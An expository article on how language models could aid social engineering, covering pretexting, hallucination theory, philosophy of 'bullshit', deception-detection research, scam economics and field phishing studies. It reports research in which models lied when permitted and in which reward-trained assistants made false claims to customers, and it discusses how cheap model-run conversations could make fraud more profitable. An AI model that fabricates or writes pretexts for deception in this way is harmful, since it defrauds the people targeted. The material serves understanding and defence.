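# Plausible fabrication and social engineering by language models

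## What pretexting is, and what it means to be fluent without being true

Social engineering is the practice of deceiving people into giving information, access or money, instead of attacking a computer system technically. The deceiver usually needs a pretext, which is an invented situation and identity that make a request look legitimate. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write pretexts in seconds. They write fluently whether or not the text is true, which may make them unusually good tools for fraud. They could also help an attacker in ways that have little to do with truth, because they are cheap to run, can work accurate personal details into a message, and can sustain long conversations.

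*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented workplace example that shows the parts of a pretext. Alex, an operations coordinator at Northbridge Civic Services, gets an email saying that Northbridge is moving its weekly scheduling workspace. The email notes that Alex coordinates the staffing schedules and says that a colleague, Taylor, has mentioned a records-migration pilot that may affect them. Suppose the email also asks Alex to open a link, and the sender is a stranger who found Alex's job, Taylor's name and the pilot on public web pages.

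| Statement | True or false | How Alex could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Alex works at Northbridge and coordinates the schedules | True | Alex already knows |
| Taylor is a colleague, and the pilot exists | True | Alex already knows |
| Taylor mentioned that the pilot may affect the schedules | False | Ask Taylor |
| The scheduling workspace is moving | False | Ask whoever runs the workspace |
| The sender works with Northbridge and is writing because of the move (implied) | False | Call Northbridge on a number Alex already has |

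Alex would need to make a phone call to discover any of the false details, because everything that can be checked at a glance is true. Suppose the workspace really is moving next week, and Taylor really did mention the pilot. Every line of the table would then be true except the last, which the email never spells out, and the email would still be an attack. The only falsehood an attacker needs is about who is asking and why. The rest can be paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true.

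Official definitions of these terms differ slightly in scope. The *social engineering* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers attempts to trick someone into revealing information such as a password; a fraud that ends in a bank transfer fits only a wider definition. Phishing is social engineering through deceptive messages sent to many people, and NIST's *phishing* entry includes impersonating a legitimate business or reputable person. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient, as in Alex's case, and vishing is done by phone. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)*, an overview from the professional body for electrical engineers, lists pretexting alongside these as a separate technique and gives the example of someone posing as an IT technician or an auditor. In practice the categories overlap, because a phishing email and a vishing call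 both need a pretext.

### How a model comes to write plausible falsehoods

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far and selects one, usually with some randomness among the likely candidates. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, gives the example of "The dog barks at the", which might continue with "cat" or "postman". The process itself doesn't check the text against the world, although many products now add steps that do, such as a web search. Often the missing check does no harm. For example, training text contains "The capital of France is Paris" far more often than the same sentence with Berlin, so the probable continuation is also true.

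The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers fit the model to an enormous collection of text. One might blame a model's errors on errors in that text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that errors would arise even if the text were flawless. Their argument compares writing with judging. Take a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are plausible errors, drawn at random. The model can serve as a judge in this test: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

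error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the probability they really have. The reasoning is short. A judge can accept an error, but only if the model gives that error more than its share of probability, in which case the model will also tend to write it. Or a judge can reject a valid statement. Then the model has put too little probability on the truth, and the missing probability has to sit somewhere, which will mostly be on errors when errors far outnumber truths.

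Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids these errors, but its δ is large because it no longer resembles the text it learned from. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

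Many facts about a workplace are like birthdays in that they can't be worked out from general knowledge. Examples are that Alex's colleague is Taylor and that Northbridge is running a records pilot. A model without that information can still invent a colleague and a project that would look as good as the real ones to an outsider, but Alex would notice at once. The model's inventions fit what is generally likely, but this kind of plausibility may be of limited use to an attacker because the recipient compares them with the facts of a particular office.

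After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant, which can increase or reduce fabrication. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for such tests are teaching their models to bluff. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and this preference can teach a model to fabricate in detail. But Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which RLHF and related methods reduced hallucinations, including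 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

The wrong answers that remain after all this training usually don't sound like guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging was a poor way to tell right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models also usually filled gaps without saying so. Of 471 attempted answers to questions that lacked necessary context, only 27 stated an assumption or noted what was missing.

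The usual vocabulary blurs the separate question of whether a model in some sense registers that it is guessing. A fabrication is a claim presented as fact that has no basis, and a hallucination is a fabrication that the model does not recognise as one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a theoretical argument that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input, and evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. If they do, some of what is called hallucination is fabrication by a model that had a signal it was guessing and still presented the claim as fact.

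### Lying, bullshit and chatbots

In *On Bullshit*, an essay first published in 1986, Frankfurt (2005) describes bullshit as talk without regard to truth and contrasts the bullshitter with the liar. A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he aims to put a particular falsehood in its place. The bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. He picks his statements, or makes them up, to suit his purpose, and he always hides "what he is up to". Some of his statements may well be true. Frankfurt compares the result to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy and still be faulty because of how it was made.

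A human pretexter is both a liar and a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense. Someone who calls Alex and claims to be from the IT department is lying about his identity, because he knows he doesn't work there. He is bullshitting about the outage, the deadline and the helpful colleague, since he would use true details just as readily. Frankfurt thought the bullshitter has more freedom than the liar because he can fake the context as well. That freedom shrinks when the listener knows the context better than the speaker does. A spear phisher is closer to Frankfurt's careful liar, who must design his falsehood "under the guidance of" the truth.

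In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, applied the idea to ChatGPT. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth, and call it hard if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what they are doing and soft if not. They argue that a language model produces at least soft bullshit, because a system with no attitudes has no concern for truth.

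Fisher objects that if a model has no mind, it is doubtful that it says anything, and something that says nothing cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" have not greeted anyone. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without mental states, as issuing content in response to a factual question without having assessed that content for truth or falsity. On this definition, whether a system bullshits depends on how it works. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers and a good-natured smile. In November it answered the same question by saying there was no record of such an incident, though other users could still get the invented story. A system that checks its output against some source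 is not bullshitting in Fisher's sense, even if the source is bad and the output false.

In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) objects on other grounds, arguing that a chatbot lacks the ulterior motive Frankfurt attributes to bullshitters. Indifference to truth isn't enough, since an actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to its truth and nobody calls that bullshit. Routledge also argues that a model can track truth indirectly, much as a compass helps a walker find north by tracking a magnetic field.

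These are fair objections to a blanket verdict on chatbots, but they give little comfort about pretexts. A fraudster supplies the missing motive. The compass works for Shakespeare and Paris because the training text contains many true sentences about them, but the text doesn't describe Alex's colleagues. An attacker might welcome Fisher's check, because a model that checks its draft against accurate information about Alex no longer bullshits about Alex and may write a more convincing email. We can't judge much about how dangerous a model is from whether the word "bullshit" applies to it.

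*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's indifference to truth. It correlates the probability the model assigns to a statement when answering a multiple-choice question with whether the model goes on to assert that statement. The Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is this correlation. The index is near 1 when the model's claims are unrelated to its internal estimates, and near 0 when they follow those estimates or systematically invert them, as a liar's would.

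### Three sources of falsehood

A false sentence in a model's output may be there because the operator ordered it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argue with volunteers either for or against a conspiracy theory, and allowed it to lie. By an automated fact-check, 22.8% of its claims were false when it argued for the theory and 4.5% when it argued against. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the assignment. (About nine in ten of the theories were false, which leaves an advocate short of true material.)

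Or the model may invent detail that nobody requested. For example, an operator asks for a message about a project without naming it, and the model makes up a name. The 4.5% gives a rough idea of how much falsehood appears when the task does not call for any, but it was measured on famous topics. The rate should be much higher for private facts about one workplace, for the same reason that applies to birthdays.

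Finally, training may have rewarded invention. Liang and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as shopping assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The customer wanted a certain feature, and the assistant had information showing that the cheapest product had it, information showing that the product lacked it, or no information either way. When it had no information either way, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% after. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. They conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused about it.

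In the same experiment, paltering and unverified claims harmed customers' choices about equally before training. Afterwards, the harm from paltering had nearly doubled, while the harm from unverified claims had hardly changed. The experiment used two small, old models and a very crude reward, and on two broader sets of tests misleading behavior increased by only about 4 to 10%. The result shows that training can produce indifference to truth, but leaves open how much the training of commercial models produces.

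Each source of falsehood calls for a different remedy. For lies a model is told to write, the remedies are refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, and honesty rules that forbid it to deceive on an operator's behalf. Better information and a readiness to admit ignorance address fabrication that nobody requested, and a better reward addresses falsehoods that the model learned because training rewarded them. None of these remedies necessarily prevents the central falsehood of a pretext. If an operator gives a model only true facts about Alex and asks for a friendly note, the model can write the note without stating anything false. The deception happens when a stranger sends it under someone else's name.

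### What could give a model an advantage

Whatever makes people believe invented stories in general, an advantage for models over human attackers needs its own explanation. The candidates predict different things.

If the advantage comes from indifference to truth, a model that may fabricate should beat the same model under a truth constraint (an instruction to use only accurate claims), because it can keep a good line that an honest writer would have to give up as false. Truthfulness training, which is meant to make a model's statements accurate or to stop it asserting what it takes to be false, should then make attacks less effective. Costello and colleagues also set out the opposite expectation. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and people respond to the strength of an argument, so fabrication might be a handicap.

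Fluency concerns only grammar, tone and register, though it is easily confused with indifference to truth. If fluency is what makes a message persuasive, a polished message should persuade more people than a clumsy one with the same content, whether or not that content is true. Models should then help poor writers a great deal, including people writing in a second language, but hardly help skilled con artists.

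Contextual fit, meaning how well a story matches what the recipient knows of their own work, relationships and routines, is in tension with indifference. It predicts that correct details raise success and that wrong ones can make a message less convincing than if it had left them out. In explanations collected by Francia and colleagues, working adults said that details matching their roles and routines made a message credible, while incorrect or vague ones raised suspicion. If fit matters most, the attacker's best tool is an accurate model with good information about the target.

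Language models may also persuade through the sheer number of claims they make. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o made about 35 claims per conversation, of which 12 or 13 were concrete, checkable and relevant to the belief in question. If quantity persuades, success should rise with claim density (the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation), and true claims should work as well as false ones. A short email should show little of this effect because it has room for only a few claims.

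Low cost would work differently from all of these, because it would help the attacker without improving any single message. Suppose a successful deception brings in 500 dollars. If a tailored email takes 20 dollars of someone's time, the attacker breaks even when one in 25 succeeds; at ten cents an email, one in 5,000 is enough. If this explanation is right, success rates should be no better than a human's, and perhaps worse, but there should be far more attempts, including on people who were not worth targeting before.

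A language model can answer each of a target's doubts at any hour and keep its story straight over weeks, which human fraudsters find tiring. This advantage should be close to nothing in a single email and grow with the number of exchanges.

Several of these explanations may be true at once, and an experiment can easily vary more than one by accident. A model with a target's job history will write a message that fits better and is probably longer. A ban on false claims might also reduce the number of claims, but in the experiments of Costello and colleagues, relevant checkable claims barely fell, from 12.6 per conversation to 12.0, so that comparison is a reasonably clean test of accuracy. A field test that compares AI-written and human-written emails only by click rate, the share of recipients who open the link, is much less informative. It cannot separate the effect of fluency from that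 of fit, or detect any advantage from AI-written emails being cheaper to produce.

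## Theory: when an invented story is believed

The email about the scheduling workspace works if Alex never asks whether it is genuine. Psychologists have studied how well people tell lies from truths when they try, and how often they try at all. Nearly all of this research is about human liars, so it isn't direct evidence of what a language model adds. But it shows which parts of deceiving someone are hard for people, and a model could help with those parts.

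### Believing by default

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 judges each assessed 16 messages of just under a minute, half of them lies, with no training and no way to look anything up. Overall, judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and no group averaged better than 73%. They leaned towards belief, accepting 61% of the truths but catching only 47% of the lies.

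Seeing the speaker doesn't help people much in detecting lies. Judges who read a transcript did better than judges who watched silent video, and about as well as judges who could both see and hear the speaker. Speakers with a strong reason to want to be believed looked less honest on video, whether or not they were lying, but they didn't sound less honest. Lies that the speaker had time to prepare were slightly harder to detect. An email doesn't show its writer's face, and the writer can prepare for as long as they like, but human phishers had these advantages long before language models.

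People probably miss lies because liars give few clear signs, rather than because people look for the wrong ones, such as averted eyes. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations and found that people rely on the better cues, whatever they tell researchers, but that even these cues are weak. Its meta-analyses also found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). A model that writes polished office prose will rarely give that impression.

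Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, thinks such experiments understate how trusting people are, because the researcher's question makes people consider the possibility of a lie. According to his truth-default theory, people ordinarily accept what others tell them without considering whether it is true. They become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction within the story, a conflict with something they know, or a warning from someone else. If they then find too little evidence of a lie, they go back to believing.

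Levine considers this a sensible way to live, because most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. If nine messages in ten are honest, Bond and DePaulo's figures imply that their judges would be right about 60% of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. But people don't suspect a liar who avoids the triggers. They usually discover lies afterwards, from evidence or a confession. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to AI and opens with students who used references that a model had made up. Levine argues that without a trigger, people don't consider whether such material is accurate, and that the best way to find out is to check the facts.

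The main objection is that there may be no default. Street (2015), in *ALIED* (short for Adaptive Lie Detector), argues that people make an informed guess, using good information about a particular statement when they have it and otherwise going by what they know of the situation. People are honest in most situations, so listeners look trusting. But police officers, who expect lies, lean towards disbelief, and people in such situations can disbelieve as quickly and easily as others believe. Street also objects that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, so one can attribute any act of disbelief to a trigger after the fact. Levine says that researchers have now tested and replicated all the theory's major claims, and that he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own data. That is a good answer to doubts about the evidence, but it doesn't address Street's objection to the list. The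 two have since compared their accounts in a joint article, *Lie–truth judgments* (2024).

Fraud may be one of the situations where people lean towards disbelief. *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit*, a journal editorial, describes a survey by Junger and colleagues in which more people had nearly fallen for a fraud than had fallen for one. Such a survey would miss victims who never found out. Levine and Street would both expect Alex to believe the email in an ordinary office, where most messages from colleagues are honest. They would probably disagree about an office that has just had a wave of attacks. Street would expect the staff to start doubting genuine messages too, whereas Levine would expect them to gradually go back to trusting messages, unless something about a particular one alarms them.

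It is also unclear how much suspicion helps. Stel and colleagues (2020) propose in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* that distrust can make people worse judges, because they then reason from false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine (2021) finds this implausible in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, because the usual cues are mostly uninformative rather than misleading. He argues that careful thought does help when a message contains something that can expose the lie. If he is right, Alex would learn almost nothing from rereading the email for signs of dishonesty, but could settle the matter by comparing it with what Alex knows about the workspace.

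### What makes a story feel true

People who don't check a claim may judge it by how easily they take it in, which psychologists call processing fluency. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy ones true slightly more often. Repetition seems to have a similar effect, because a familiar sentence takes less effort to take in. In a 1977 study, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate how true plausible statements seemed in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for statements repeated in every session, whether true or false, but not for the others.

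The repetition effect is well supported. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues estimated it at 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and in 2015 Fazio and colleagues found it even for claims that contradicted what participants knew. Researchers disagree about whether it extends to absurd claims. Pennycook and colleagues found no effect in 2018 for statements such as "The earth is a perfect square," but Lacassagne and colleagues found one in 2022.

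The evidence is much weaker for the related claim that hard-to-read text makes people think harder. In 2007 Alter and colleagues reported that people did better on trick questions when the font was difficult to read, apparently for this reason. If so, clumsy text might put readers on their guard. But in 2015 Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found that difficult fonts did not improve people's answers.

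We should be careful about applying these findings to phishing. Fluency in these experiments means ease of processing, whereas a model's fluency means correct grammar and the right tone. An awkward email from the IT department may well make Alex suspicious, but perhaps only because Alex knows the IT department doesn't write like that. The effect of repetition also requires several exposures, which an attacker can get in a long conversation but not in a single email.

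Stories may persuade in a way that separate claims do not. In a 2000 paper, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave readers a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in the story, a state Green and Brock call transportation, agreed more with beliefs that fitted it, for example about restricting psychiatric patients' freedom. They also marked fewer passages as ringing false. Whether the researchers presented the story as fact or fiction made no difference.

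The weak point is that the researchers mostly measured absorption rather than controlling it. Readers who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping, in which case their beliefs caused the absorption. And a message about a scheduling workspace is hardly a story. If transportation matters to fraud, it should appear in romance and investment scams that run for weeks and involve a character the target comes to care about.

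Detail can also make a story seem more likely, even though adding detail can't raise its probability. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

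Professional analysts made the same mistake at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a suspension would follow. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. A pretext often includes this kind of reason. Adding "because we are moving the workspace" to "Please sign in again" makes the story less probable, but it probably sounds more convincing.

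Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig object that the participants may not have been illogical. In everyday English "probable" can mean "plausible", and someone who hears "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take it to mean a teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that the wording matters. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the larger figure to the combination, compared with 25% when they asked for numbers out of 100 men. The dispute matters less for fraud than for theories of reasoning, because a recipient who judges an email by its plausibility can be fooled without making a logical error.

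### The work of lying

Lying can be harder than telling the truth because a liar has to invent a story, remember it and keep it consistent with what the listener knows. A 2017 meta-analysis by Suchotzki and colleagues covered laboratory tasks in which people answer many short questions, lying on some and telling the truth on others. Lies took about one standard deviation longer. The difference is much smaller in ordinary speech. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites a meta-analysis of 41 studies in which liars were slightly slower to respond (0.18 standard deviations) and only one other cue out of nine, a higher voice, reliably accompanied lying. Bond and DePaulo point out that some everyday lies follow a script and take less effort than a scrupulously truthful answer.

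A language model probably saves a fraudster little effort on a routine lie, such as "I'm calling from the bank". It should save more when the target asks questions that the script doesn't cover, or when one person has to keep up dozens of invented identities at once.

Human liars also choose their details with care. Detail makes an account sound honest, but each detail is something an investigator might check. In 2014 Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher proposed that liars deal with this by offering details that nobody can check. In their experiments truth tellers mentioned more things that left a trace than liars did, such as a card payment, a phone call or a named companion. Later studies mostly found the same pattern, and the gap widened when interviewers said beforehand that they would look for checkable details. The evidence comes largely from a few research groups, who usually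 count the checkable details but don't check them.

The email to Alex fits the pattern, since the easily checked name is right and the invented part is a private remark. A careful human liar deliberately invents details that are hard to check, but a model filling a gap in its information has no comparable reason for caution and may invent a colleague's name as readily as a private remark.

Models may also undermine one of the few rules that seem to work against human liars. In 2023 Verschuere and colleagues told judges to assess statements only by how detailed they were, and accuracy rose to between 59% and 79%. The rule presumably works because people find it hard to invent rich detail. Models can do this easily, so there is little reason to expect the rule to work on model-written text.

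### What a wrong detail costs

How much does free invention help an attacker? That depends on whether anyone can contradict it, as an illustration with assumed numbers shows. Suppose a story contains n details. Each is wrong with probability e, and the recipient can check each with probability c. A detail gives the story away only if it is both wrong and checkable, which has probability ce. If the details are independent, then

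probability that the story escapes contradiction = (1 − ce)^n

The table gives this probability for a story with five details. An attacker with good information about the target might have an error rate of 0.02, while one who is guessing at private facts might have a rate of 0.9.

| Chance that a detail is checkable (c) | e = 0.02 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
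| 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.00001 |

A guesser who is indifferent to the truth does as well as an attacker with good information only in the top row, where nobody can check the story. Someone who tells a stranger on a dating site about an invented childhood, job abroad and late wife may be roughly in this position. Alex's office is much nearer the bottom row. A story that runs for weeks also moves down the table, because the target can compare each new message with the old ones.

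The formula also shows when another detail is worth adding. The detail multiplies the chance of escaping contradiction by (1 − ce), so it has to multiply the story's persuasiveness by more than 1/(1 − ce). When nobody can check, any gain in persuasiveness is enough. If c = 1, the detail has to make the story about 11% more persuasive when e = 0.1 and ten times as persuasive when e = 0.9.

Two simplifications in the model understate the attacker's chances. It assumes that the recipient notices every checkable error, whereas Levine would expect most people not to look. It also treats errors as independent, but in practice they cluster. An attacker who confuses two people with the same name will get everything wrong at once, and otherwise may get nothing wrong, so more stories are free of errors than the model predicts.

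### When a personal detail is evidence

Adding a detail makes a story less probable as a description of events, but the same detail can be good evidence about who sent it. Alex would be quite reasonable to trust a message more because it names Taylor, if outsiders rarely know Taylor's name. The strength of the evidence depends on how often genuine senders and impostors would include such a detail. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

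probability that the sender is genuine = g / (g + i)

where g is the chance that a genuine sender includes the detail and i is the chance that an impostor does.

Assume, again for illustration, that g is 0.6 and i is 0.02. Alex should then be 97% confident that the sender is genuine. Now suppose that software can find colleagues' names on public web pages and put them into every message, so that i rises to 0.5. The same detail now justifies only 55% confidence, hardly better than the even odds Alex started with. If Alex learned to trust such details when they were rare among impostors and hasn't noticed the change, Alex will still feel 97% sure.

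A wrong detail is evidence that the sender is an impostor. If a genuine colleague would get Taylor's name wrong in 1% of messages and an impostor in 30%, a wrong name should cut Alex's confidence that the sender is genuine from 50% to about 3%. That would help explain why incorrect details raised suspicion in the survey by Francia and colleagues.

However, few people start from even odds. If Alex thinks that nine in ten such messages are genuine, the now common detail raises Alex's confidence only from 90% to 92%. Alex mostly trusted the message before reading the name, much as Levine and Street would expect. On these assumptions, the attacker gains from accurate information that is easy to obtain, and gains nothing from being indifferent to truth. Alex needs a test that impostors still rarely pass, such as answering when Alex calls the colleague's known number.

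### Why an absurd story could pay

In the work discussed so far, a more believable story always helps the attacker. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains why some fraudsters seemed to choose less believable ones. In a web catalogue of scam emails, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34% named some other West African country. By then Google was suggesting "Nigerian scam" to people who typed "Nigeria". Herley doubted that people who could invent such elaborate stories had failed to think of another country.

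He answers that most of the fraudster's work comes after the first email. Sending a million emails takes almost no effort, but each reply starts a long correspondence, and all of that work is wasted if the person backs out at the last step. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would have backed out later. Few people still reply, but an unusually large share of them will pay.

Herley's break-even condition for talking to everyone who replies is

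d > C / (G + C)

where d is the share of them who will eventually pay, C is the cost of a conversation and G is the net gain from a person who pays. Take another illustration with assumed numbers, in which each payer hands over $2,000. At $20 a conversation G is $1,980, and the fraudster needs 1% of responders to pay. If a language model holds the conversation for $0.50, the break-even share drops to 0.025%, or one in 4,000. The next table applies this to two invented emails.

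| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| People who eventually pay | 20 (0.2%) | 10 (2%) |
| Profit at $20 a conversation | −$160,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit at $0.50 a conversation | $35,000 | $19,750 |

If each reply costs the fraudster $20 to handle, only the absurd email is worth sending, even though it finds half as many victims as the plausible one. At $0.50 per reply, the plausible email earns more, because the 9,980 people who reply but never pay cost little to handle.

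Cheap conversation also changes whom fraudsters choose to pursue after people reply. Herley imagines an attacker who scores each target and ranks a future payer above a non-payer 90% of the time. If one person in 1,000 would pay and each conversation costs $20, the attacker profits most by pursuing only the highest scorers, who by Herley's formulas include about 36% of the payers. At $0.50, the most profitable policy is to pursue about 95% of the payers, along with 44% of everyone else. Fraudsters would then pursue many people they once left alone as poor prospects.

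Cheaper conversations also make it easier for an attacker to survive a run of failures. Herley describes an attacker who spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. There is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 attempts all fail, which would leave him $20,000 in debt. At $0.50 per attempt, the same run of failures would cost him $500.

In *LLMs and Phishing* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued that labour limits human-run scams far more than the number of replies does, and that language models would remove this limit and let scammers try subtler stories on a much larger pool of victims. They also called a model's habit of confident invention "not a bug but a feature" for scams, because it lets the model carry on whatever the target writes. That claim is plausible when the model plays a stranger whose life nobody can check, but much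 less so when it poses as Alex's colleague. The argument about labour doesn't depend on invention. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) estimates that automation can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns.

Herley derived his explanation from a model and didn't test it against fraudsters' own accounts. Many of them may have copied emails that had worked for others. The reversal also assumes that most of a fraudster's work is conversation. Herley notes that thieves who empty bank accounts have to recruit people to move the money, and a chatbot doesn't eliminate that work.

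Cheap conversation would also weaken one of Herley's proposed defences, which is to flood fraudsters with false replies so that the share of real victims falls below the break-even point. Some volunteers already do this by hand. With the table's figures, 500 false replies would wipe out the absurd email's profit at $20 a conversation, while the plausible email at $0.50 a conversation would still make money until it had drawn 70,000 false replies.

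## Field studies of pretexting by people

Judges in a lie-detection experiment know that someone may be lying to them, but an employee opening an ordinary work email has no such warning. To learn how people respond in that situation, researchers have to try pretexts on people who don't expect them. Since the 1960s, a few have done so in hospitals, universities and offices, using human-written stories. Their experiments give some idea of what a pretext needs to work, and so of what a language model would have to supply or improve.

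### A doctor on the telephone

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 1966. As Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* recounts, a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The drug was a harmless sugar pill, but its label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. None of the nurses had met Dr Smith, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the hospital did not allow orders by telephone. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. All but one nurse began to comply before a hidden observer stopped them.

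Hofling's team did not make a different call to a control group, but described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, 31 of whom said they would refuse. People can't reliably predict whether they would resist, but this comparison exaggerates the point because most of the 33 were students and none had an impatient doctor on the phone.

About half of the nurses who complied said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the overdose. The rest assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when a nurse refused. Dr Smith's call broke the hospital's rules but fitted its routine, so under Levine's truth-default theory, little about it would have triggered suspicion.

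In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with a similar order, and only 2 prepared to give the overdose. This time the caller used the name of a real physician whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. A known doctor should carry at least as much authority as an unknown one, so weaker authority is unlikely to explain the drop. The order was much easier to check, because the nurses knew what too much Valium does and could ask each other about it. Nobody can say which change mattered most, because Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once and a decade had passed.

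### A message from a friend

In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) report a controlled experiment at Indiana University in April 2005. They used simple software to collect friendships from public social network pages, then sent students aged 18 to 24 an email that appeared to come from a friend. The control group received the same message from an invented person with a university address. According to Schneier (2007), in *Phishing Studies*, the message was one short, casual line with a link. The link led to a site that plainly did not belong to the university and asked for the student's university password.

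The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the student entered a valid password, which the university's own system checked without storing it. Messages sent in a friend's name deceived 349 of 487 students (72%), while those sent in a stranger's name deceived 15 of 94 (16%). None of the students had received a warning. The researchers had picked students who disclosed a lot about themselves online, so the rates may not hold for students in general. But the wording was the same in both groups, so the difference of 56 percentage points almost certainly comes from the sender's name.

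After taking the password, the site displayed a message claiming that it was overloaded and asking the student to try again later. Many victims had more than one chance to notice the deception, and a few submitted their passwords more than 80 times.

Jagatic and colleagues meant to send a third group a message that appeared to come from several friends and to have been forwarded by one of them. Because of a programming error, recipients instead got an email that they had apparently written themselves and that was addressed to someone else. Some thought it was a virus, but 139 of 260 (53%) gave up their passwords. This nonsensical message succeeded far more often than a coherent one from a stranger, though the comparison is rough because its recipients were unusually well-connected students.

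### Keys, downloads and personal details

Jan-Willem Bullée and colleagues in the Netherlands tested pretexts in person, by telephone and by email. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 31 people playing offenders visited 118 employees in their offices and used a script to ask for their office keys. Of the employees who had received no warning, 62.5% handed them over. Half of the visitors presented themselves as having authority, but this made no significant difference.

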